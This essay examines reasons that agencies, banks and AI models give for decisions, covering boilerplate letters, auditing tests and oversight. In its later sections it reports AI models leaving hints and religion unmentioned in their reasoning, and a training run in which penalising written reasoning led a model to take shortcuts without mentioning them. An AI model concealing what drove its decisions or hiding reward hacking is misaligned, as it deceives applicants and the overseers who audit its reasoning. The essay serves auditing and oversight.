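The same is true of public bodies. The disability agency has no profit to calculate, but its pass mark of 50 still sets a trade-off between wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. If the agency considers one wrongful payment as bad as five wrongful refusals, an applicant won't discover that by correcting her medical records, but an elected legislature should know it and may well disagree.

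If an AI system reset the bank's pass mark every week to maximise profit, the mark could drift as the disability agency's cut-off did, even if every refusal came with a true explanation. The most important things to disclose would then be the objective that people gave the system and what the system sacrifices to meet it.

A bank does not have to repeat all this in every letter. It can justify each rule once, when adopting or changing it, by stating the aim, the main alternative the bank rejected and whom the rule disadvantages. Each letter then needs only the facts about the borrower, the rule, how it applies to those facts, and a sentence on the rule's purpose. If the bank considers its profit margins confidential, it can give them to the regulator, much as the Court of Justice requires for disputed trade secrets. But the public should learn that most of the people the bank refuses at this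 level of risk would have repaid.

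## Recognising and preventing boilerplate

Boilerplate is standard wording that satisfies a duty to give reasons while telling the reader almost nothing about the case. An agency that writes "you do not meet the conditions" to every grant applicant who applied late, earns too much or forgot to sign the form has complied on paper but given nobody a reason they could dispute. Standard wording can still be a good reason. If 200 people apply after the deadline, the agency can send them all the same letter saying their applications were late, and each will learn exactly why it turned them down.

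### Why institutions send standard text

Ordinary incentives are enough to produce boilerplate, even without bad faith. Suppose a specific letter takes €8 worth of a clerk's time to write and gives the recipient something to use in an appeal. If one such letter in 200 leads to an extra appeal, and an appeal costs the agency €2,000, the extra appeals add an average of €10 to the cost of each specific letter.

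A vague letter costs almost nothing to write, and it is risky only if somebody reads it and can punish the agency for it. If inspectors check one letter in 1,000 and fine the agency €5,000 for each vague one they find, the expected fine is €5 per vague letter. If a specific letter costs €18 more to write, the agency still saves €13 on every refusal by being vague, or €1.3 million a year if it refuses 100,000 people.

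Fear of litigation can make documents longer, as with the defensive paperwork Caputo describes. In a short letter to one person, it encourages vague wording, because a lawyer can prove a specific statement wrong.

### What online platforms tell their users

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove a post or suspend an account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. A platform must state what it has restricted, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or contract term the user's content broke and why, and how the user can seek redress.

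Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days in 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. They most often reported the violation as an "other" breach of their own terms. Many of these decisions have little to do with speech, since Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*.

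The best evidence of boilerplate comes from the database's early months. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. The database has one compulsory free-text field, where platforms can describe the facts behind a decision in up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping filled this field with the same list of things it considers when reviewing products in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its statements that the decision followed "own-initiative investigations". Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, which said only that the item violated the terms of use.

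The length of an entry was a poor guide to how much it said about the case. Google Shopping's entries averaged 433 characters and Instagram's 51, but neither platform usually described the case. AliExpress did better, for example by telling a seller that the brand name on a product was wrong.

These figures make some platforms look worse than they were. Google Shopping used a separate field to name the rule a seller had broken, and in 37% of cases this was a ban on promotional text over a product image. The wording is standard, but a seller who reads it knows to change the image. Facebook cited the same section of its terms in all of its roughly 13 million statements, which is much less useful. Users may also have received fuller messages than the copies in the database, so the study is better evidence of what the public can learn than of what each user knew.

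More standardised reporting has not solved the problem. In 2025 the Commission introduced common templates for the summary reports that platforms publish alongside the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these reports with 630 million database entries from eight social media platforms. YouTube reported acting about 30 million times on its own initiative to enforce its terms on user content, but the database held about 170,000 matching statements. X reported 20.9 million such actions and submitted no statements for them.

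The platforms also contradicted themselves about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported using it extensively, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, but made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible for manual moderation. The Commission's 43% is therefore based on the labels platforms chose, and could be far from the true share. Inability is unlikely to explain X's labels, because its summary report was among the most detailed and consistent of the eight platforms' reports.

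A user who disagrees with a platform can take the dispute to an independent body. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms in one reporting period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People choose which disputes to pursue, so this figure doesn't show that half of all platform decisions are wrong, and the case count excludes complaints that users made directly to platforms. But platforms issue billions of statements of reasons, so they have little cause to fear that an independent reviewer will see a vague one.

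### What American lenders tell people they refuse

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons to be specific, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, includes a sample form with a checklist. A lender can tick reasons such as "length of employment", "unable to verify income" or "excessive obligations in relation to income", or tick "other" and write its own.

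Some of these reasons are more useful to a borrower than others. Someone whose lender could not verify her income can send payslips. "Length of employment" is less helpful, because it doesn't tell her how long she would have to wait, and the rules do not require a lender to explain how a factor relates to the risk of default. There is little evidence of what borrowers do with these notices, but the courts have seen the checklist fail. In a 1983 case, a federal appeals court criticised General Motors' lending arm for telling a customer only that his credit references were insufficient. He could not tell whether he had too few references or the wrong kind.

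AI makes a fixed checklist less suitable, because a model may rely on data that nobody considered when drafting the form. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in guidance that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the form if it is not the real one. If a model refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, not just cite "purchasing history".

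The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) revoked both documents, along with dozens of others, on 12 May 2025. The bureau said it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was already cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued a replacement in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management to lenders, and the article's description of the replacement closely matches the 2022 document, so a lender should find the official text before relying on the replacement.

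The duty still applies, because the withdrawn guidance only interpreted it. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the ban on ticking the nearest box comes from the official commentary on Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, has also advised lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

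Borrowers and state attorneys general can still sue, but lenders now have less reason to expect that anyone will check the reasons they give. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said it will enforce only what statutes require it to. It has also dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. An analyst could have used that data to see whether a lender gave every business the same reason.

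From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This should help people find false entries, but it does not tell them which data mattered to the decision.

### Does AI solve the problem?

A language model can write a different letter for every applicant for a fraction of a cent each, which removes the €8 of clerk's time in the earlier example. But a specific letter still costs the agency €10 in extra appeals, while a vague one carries an expected fine of €5, so the agency would save money by having the model write vague letters.

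AI makes enforcement cheaper. When clerks wrote the letters, inspectors would have had to check about one in 275 for the expected fine to exceed the €18 cost of giving specific reasons. With AI, that cost falls to about €10, so checking one in 400 is enough, because the expected fine is then €12.50.

Inspectors would also have to recognise an empty letter, which is harder when no two letters look alike. Suppose a benefit for carers requires at least 35 hours of care a week, and a language model writes this refusal:

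> Dear Ms Reid, thank you for telling us how you have looked after your father since his stroke in March. We read your care diary and his doctor's letter closely, and we recognise how demanding this must be. Unfortunately, the evidence does not show that you meet the conditions for this benefit.

The details in this letter are specific to Ms Reid, but the agency could give the same reason to everyone it refuses. If it has eight grounds for refusal and uses them equally often, she would need the answers to three yes-or-no questions to find out which one applied to her. She can't get any of those answers from the letter, because it describes her life without naming the ground.

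Readers can use AI too. Trujillo and colleagues describe research in which language models matched platforms' statements to the most relevant clauses in their policies. This could help a user guess which rule the platform applied, but it would not commit the platform to that rule.

### Do people notice empty explanations?

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a university photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue.

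The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. For twenty pages, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason and 42% when given the real one. People seem to have paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait, and losing a benefit is far more serious than waiting for a photocopier.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried a similar experiment with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust in the system as those who saw real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that people cannot tell empty explanations from real ones.

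Ms Reid sees only her own letter, so however carefully she reads it, she cannot tell that the agency gave thousands of others the same reason. An auditor should therefore not rely on surveys of whether applicants found their letters clear or considerate, since Ms Reid might rate hers highly on both.

### Three tests for an auditor

Ms Reid's diary records 31 hours of active care a week, plus 14 hours when she is asleep but on call. The agency could have sent her this:

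> You must provide at least 35 hours of care a week. Your diary shows 31. We did not count the 14 hours when you were asleep but on call, because our rules count only active care.

An auditor can compare the two letters in three ways.

To test for boilerplate, the auditor takes 20 files that the agency refused on different grounds, removes the name, date and other identifying details from one letter, and asks a colleague which file it belongs to. The first letter could pass just because it mentions the father's stroke, so the auditor should also remove background details and keep only the stated reason. "The evidence does not show that you meet the conditions" fits all 20 files, so the colleague would have only a one in 20 chance of choosing the right one. The figures in the second letter would probably identify Ms Reid's file. The files need to involve different grounds because an agency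 shouldn't fail for sending the same accurate letter to everyone who missed a deadline.

On a test copy of the agency's system, the auditor changes a decisive fact by replacing the 31 hours with 20. The first letter might stay the same, but the second should give the figure as 20. If the auditor enters 36 hours instead, the agency should either approve the claim or refuse it on another ground. The auditor then changes an irrelevant fact, such as replacing the father's stroke with a mother's dementia. The first letter's wording would change even though its reason did not, while the second letter should stay the same.

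An auditor can test for boilerplate by asking people who received letters what they would dispute and what evidence they would send. With only the first letter, Ms Reid might get another report from her father's doctor, although nobody doubted that he was ill. With the second, she could show that she gets up several times a night, or argue that being on call should count as care. The auditor compares each answer with the reason recorded in the agency's file and counts how many answers could change the result.

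Specific but false reasons could pass all three tests, so auditors need other methods to catch them. But a modest random sample is enough to find boilerplate. If an auditor tests 200 letters and none is empty, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the agency's letters are empty. She should draw a separate sample for each main ground of refusal, because an agency might give specific reasons about missed deadlines but use boilerplate about medical evidence.

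The agency also needs an incentive to fix vague letters. One option is to start the deadline for appeals only when the applicant receives a specific reason. If an agency sent 100,000 vague refusals, applicants could still appeal them years later, and the agency could start the deadline only by writing to each applicant again with a specific reason.

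## Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

A reason can be specific and still be false. Suppose the carers' agency used software that marked Ms Reid's claim down because of her postcode, and a clerk then noticed that her diary showed only 31 hours of active care. The letter about the 31 hours would give a post hoc rationale, a plausible reason that was written after the decision and did not drive it. If Ms Reid proved that she provides 36 hours of care, the agency could refuse her again on another ground. Sceptics suspect that most official reasons are like this, and that a duty to give reasons therefore mainly produces rationalisations.

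### How people justify what they have already decided

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

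Some judges admit that they decide a case before they work out their reasons. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he thought about a case until he had a hunch about the right result, and set out the reasoning afterwards in his written opinion. Other judges describe opinions that "won't write", where they try to justify a result and end up changing it. Writing reasons can therefore improve a decision that began as a hunch, as long as the judge is still free to change her mind.

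*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment on how much this freedom matters. The researchers asked 325 people about four controversial issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a stranger. The researchers described the stranger as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

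People who knew the stranger's views shifted their own toward those views. People who did not know them and had not yet taken a position thought about the issues in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position mostly looked for arguments to defend it.

These were volunteers discussing politics, not officials deciding cases, but other research has found mixed effects too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff. Having to justify themselves sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over information that was more accurate. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) summarises its findings. In some studies, accountability made people better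 at estimating probabilities and more attentive to evidence against their views. In others, it made them more defensive and more willing to keep spending on a failing project.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps makes people expect, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. A benefits agency could apply this by having examiners draft their reasons before they choose a result, and by drawing reviewers at random from a panel whose members disagree. If a single tribunal with well-known opinions reads every file, examiners will learn what to write to satisfy it.

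### Planting a hint to see if a model admits using it

Nisbett and Wilson could not wipe a shopper's memory and ask her to choose again with the stockings in a different order. Researchers can do this with an AI model. Many models now produce written reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. To test whether this text includes what actually drove the answer, researchers take four steps:

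1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the model acknowledged the hint.

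In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. When the Anthropic researchers trained a model with rewards for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

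Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint came from someone who had broken into the answer key.

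These numbers depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A regulator that writes a required faithfulness rate into law should therefore also specify the test.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. Still, this result matters more for a duty to give reasons, because an applicant receives the equivalent of the final answer. Agencies should therefore keep the model's written reasoning for each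 decision, so that an auditor can compare it with the letter sent to the applicant.

### Hidden factors in loans and hiring

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated factors in decisions about loans, job interviews and university places, which are more realistic than exam questions with planted hints. An AI model reads some applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style. The method then produces two versions of each application that differ only in one factor, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports factors that change decisions more than chance would explain and that the tested model rarely cites.

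Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other without citing religion in either case. It gave the debt-to-income ratio as the decisive problem in the rejection, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

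If a bank sent the rejected applicant a letter about his debts, every statement in it could be true. The letter would pass all the tests for boilerplate, but he could not learn from it that one sentence about his religion had changed the result. Across 100,000 applicants, a 3.7-percentage-point difference would amount to a net 3,700 decisions.

All seven models in the study were influenced by factors that they did not cite, including some that few people would think to check. For example, two versions of Google's Gemma favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The models date from 2025, so an auditor should test the system an agency uses instead of relying on these results. The method can also miss biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases. It also cannot detect the influence of a factor that nobody thinks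 to propose.

### Why punishing bad reasons can hide them

A company that finds its model writing about improper shortcuts might train it not to write about them. Google did this by accident in a small training run, not part of any product, when a penalty for "reward hacking" (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also fell on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

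*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by words associated with them. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

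The model still discussed nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained worthwhile. But the problem had grown by a quarter, and an overseer who only counted mentions would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

An agency could easily recreate this problem. Suppose it retrains its software every year on the results of appeals, and counts a refusal as good if the tribunal upholds it. If the tribunal overturns every refusal that cites a postcode, the software could improve its record by ignoring postcodes, or by still using them and citing something else. The tribunal sees only the stated reasons, so it couldn't tell which change had been made.

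The law can respond by treating a bad reason more leniently than a false one, though it still can't accept the bad reason. A tribunal would overturn a refusal based on a postcode, and the agency would have to fix its system, but the tribunal would fine the agency only if testing showed that its stated reasons were not the ones that drove its decisions. The law should also forbid agencies and their suppliers to train a model on whether its written reasoning looks acceptable. One small training run is limited evidence for this rule, but Anthropic also found in its experiment that models can learn to exploit something without learning to mention it.

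### Explanations fitted to a model afterwards

Many scoring models produce no written reasoning. To explain their results, banks and agencies often use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score. Two such methods can give different results even if both are calculated correctly.

Suppose a bank's model deducts 12 points for a missed payment. It also deducts 20 points from anyone who is both self-employed and new to their address, but nothing for either fact alone. An applicant with all three characteristics loses 32 points.

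One method changes each fact separately and records how many points she would get back. A popular alternative called SHAP starts, in its simplest form, with an applicant who has none of the three characteristics. It adds them one by one in every possible order and averages the points lost when each one is added. Self-employment lowers the score by 0 points if it is added before the new address and by 20 if it is added after, for an average of 10.

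| Characteristic | Points regained by changing it alone | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed | 20 | 10 |
| New address | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 12 | 12 |

The missed payment ranks first under SHAP and last under the other method because the two methods measure different things. A bank that would rather not discuss how it treats self-employed people can choose SHAP and cite the missed payment in its letter to the customer.

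Another method, LIME, makes random changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Because these changes are random, two runs on the same applicant can produce different explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* gives LIME its lowest rating for stability.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. She has assumed that being two years older makes no difference and that having more than $14,000 could not hurt. With a complicated model, either assumption may be wrong, even though the original explanation was correct. She has no way of knowing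 whether they hold for the bank's model.

Günther and colleagues propose that the bank should send an "explanation card" with its advice. In their example, the bank advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks and states on the card that the advice holds for any larger amount, but not if he opens a current account, and perhaps not if he changes jobs. This would make a true explanation much more useful. But the bank has to work out these limits mathematically, and the example uses a decision tree, a fairly simple model.

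None of these methods can show on its own that a decision was wrong. They describe how a model responds to its inputs, so SHAP would give the missed payment 12 points even if the applicant never missed it, or if people who miss one payment are unlikely to default. Somebody has to check the applicant's record and the default rate separately. If an attribution shows that a model used race, a lawyer can say that the decision was unlawful, but an attribution that shows only legitimate factors does not prove that a decision was sound. Günther and colleagues note that people can also manipulate these methods, so a company with something to hide could build a model that produces innocent-looking explanations.

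### Making the stated reason drive the decision

An agency can design its process so that the decision has to follow from the reason. A language model would read Ms Reid's file and record only the facts the rule calls for, in her case 31 hours of active care. An ordinary program with no access to the file would then compare 31 with the required 35 and refuse the claim. Young describes research systems that similarly translate a question into program code and run the code to get the answer.

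Ms Reid's postcode could not affect the program's comparison, but it could affect the count if the language model treated broken nights more generously in some areas than in others. The approach also suits only rules that an agency can turn into a calculation, which excludes questions such as whether a child is safe at home.

A scoring model simple enough to read gives similar protection, but is sometimes less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that institutions should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If the plumber's bank uses the formula with four inputs, anyone with the formula and her data can check whether her letter matches the calculation. But people chose the weights in that formula, and their published reasons for choosing them could also be rationalisations, which the formula would not reveal.

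#### Testing reasons by what they predict

If a stated reason is real, it should help people predict what the system will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in only one or two characteristics. A model decided the first case and explained its decision. Other AI models then predicted what it would decide in the second case, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure of success was

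(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed between 11% and about 37% of predictors' errors. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would remove 30% of them. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had made the same decision, even if the other model was more capable. This is good evidence that AI explanations are more than rationalisation. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong.

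In the income and cancer cases that Mayne and colleagues examined more closely, the misleading explanations rarely concerned race or sex. They more often involved factors central to the task, such as education when predicting income, which suggests that the models had trouble describing complicated judgments. But Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated effects of race and sex, so an auditor should test for both kinds of failure.

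Auditors can use this approach without understanding how a system works, and can test human examiners the same way by giving them matched files. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a 2026 study, used human readers as well as AI judges, which is sensible because people will receive the letters. But small effects are detectable only in large samples. In 200 pairs of loan applications, the effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found would be a difference of about seven decisions, too few for an auditor testing dozens of factors to distinguish confidently from chance. Passing the test also means only that nobody has yet found a case where the stated reason fails.

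#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that used this approach to identify "Reasoning Theater", in which a model settles on an answer early and then keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Hutcheson admitted doing something close to this, and no reader could have found it in the text alone. Arcuschin and colleagues cite other research that located representations of race and sex inside models and showed that these representations caused biased hiring decisions.

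These methods can show that a stated reason is false, but they cannot yet identify all the real ones. An auditor has to know what to look for and needs access to the model's internal workings, which a supplier may refuse. An agency should therefore secure that access in the purchase contract.

### Can a rationalisation still bind an institution?

Giving a reason commits an institution to deciding similar cases in the same way, a point that the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer developed in 1995. Defenders of reason-giving can reply that it doesn't matter where a reason came from, provided the institution has to stick to it. The carers' agency would be committed to refusing everyone else with 31 hours, even if a clerk invented that reason after the software refused Ms Reid.

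This is a real constraint, and it may be the best one available for human officials, whose minds nobody can rerun. But an institution might not stick to its stated reason. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved and killed four women. The model chose not to swerve, and its stated reason was that it would follow the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

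Many reasons are also too flexible to constrain later decisions. After refusing one application because "your debts are too high", Claude Sonnet 4 could decide that other factors outweigh the same debts in another application without openly contradicting itself. If the stated reason had been "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income", the inconsistency would have been obvious. The defence therefore works best for reasons that include a threshold or a definite condition.

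Testing a stated reason also requires someone to compare cases, including approvals. The rejected borrower has a letter citing his debts, but the bank has no duty to tell an approved borrower why the same debts did not matter. An agency could have software check every new decision, including approvals, against the reasons it gave over the past year, and hold back any that conflict. AI makes it practical to run this check on every file, and the agency would then have to follow even an invented reason in later cases.

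Even if an agency is held to the reasons it gives, false reasons can still mislead the people trying to steer it. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people a year and cites gaps in their treatment records. The legislature decides that this is unfair and forbids the agency to consider such gaps. If the gaps were the real reason, most of these people should now qualify. If the agency refuses nearly all of them again for "insufficient medical evidence", the gaps were probably not the real reason, and changing the rule had little effect. To make this easier to detect, the law could require an agency to list every ground for a refusal in its first letter and forbid it to add new ones later unless the facts change.

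## Providing enough scrutiny of AI-supplied reasons

Even specific and truthful reasons achieve little unless somebody reads them and notices the bad ones. Suppose a benefits agency makes 3 million decisions a year and employs 200 reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and need 30 minutes to read a file and the reasons for the decision. The reviewers can read 640,000 cases a year, or 21% of the total. If AI lets the agency make 30 million decisions a year and it hires no more reviewers, they can read only 2%.

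### How far sampling helps

Reviewers don't have to read every case to find a fault that affects many of them. Suppose a fault is present in a share *p* of cases, and reviewers recognise it in a share *r* of the affected cases they read. To be 95% sure of finding at least one instance, they need to read *n* randomly chosen cases, where

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pr*)

| Cases with the fault | How often reviewers recognise it | Cases to read | Hours of work |
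| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Always | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | Always | 2,995 | 1,498 |
| 1% | One time in five | 1,497 | 749 |
| 1% | Never | No number is enough | – |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so 299 cases are enough whether the agency makes 3 million decisions or 30 million. One person could read them in just over a month and discover a fault that affects 30,000 people a year.

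However, a single instance may look like a clerical slip. To find five instances of the 1% fault with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 900 cases. Sampling also works badly for small groups. If the agency wrongly refuses 100 people with a rare disease, reviewers would need to read about 90,000 random files to be confident of finding one of them. Sampling people with rare diseases separately takes much less reading, but somebody has to think of doing so, and each separate sample adds work. Reading 299 cases for each of 400 combinations of benefit, region and ground for refusal would occupy 37 reviewers for a year.

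The last row of the table describes a refusal that depended on the applicant's postcode, although the letter gave a plausible reason about her hours of care. A reviewer cannot detect this fault by comparing letters with files, however many she reads. Only tests that change the inputs and rerun the decision can reveal it.

For other faults, the agency can estimate *r* by planting errors. If reviewers catch 10 of 50, they recognise about one in five. Giving them two hours per case instead of 30 minutes would be worthwhile for sampling only if they caught at least four times as many.

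### What reviewers catch

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

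Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue sample and then saw advice from an AI system. They switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Some of the 560 assessments came with correct advice, so the rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

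People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group abandoned their own answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer who overrules sound decisions also does harm, so an agency should include some correct but surprising decisions among the planted errors.

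Motivation may partly explain why only some studies find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. But Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing familiar work, so expertise is not enough protection.

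The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A benefits agency can create this problem by letting reviewers approve a refusal with one click but requiring a page of justification to overturn it. Caputo suggests requiring officials to give their own reasons in the highest-stakes cases, whichever way they decide. He also suggests monitoring how quickly they approve AI recommendations and how often they override them. A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate, so a better test is whether officials catch errors planted in the recommendations.

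#### Do explanations help reviewers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but could not easily check the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, and others saw one of several kinds of explanation. The published results imply these rates of acceptance:

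| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. An argument only for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by five, so it gave people some information. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them is therefore too strong. With 25 people in each group, chance could explain several of the differences in acceptance.

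Two other experiments suggest that explanations have modest effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using the AI's explanations in 55.5% of cases where the AI was correct and 48.1% of cases where it was not. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations of how fair an AI system's parole recommendations were. Forty-eight participants agreed with the system 58.9% of the time without these explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

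*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that helps explain these mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For a benefits agency, this favours reasons that point to a page in the file, such as the surgeon's report that the applicant can sit for six hours. A reviewer can check that in a minute, whereas checking a summary of the whole file takes as long as reading the file. The earlier research also found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, so reviewers in the sample should record their own decision first.

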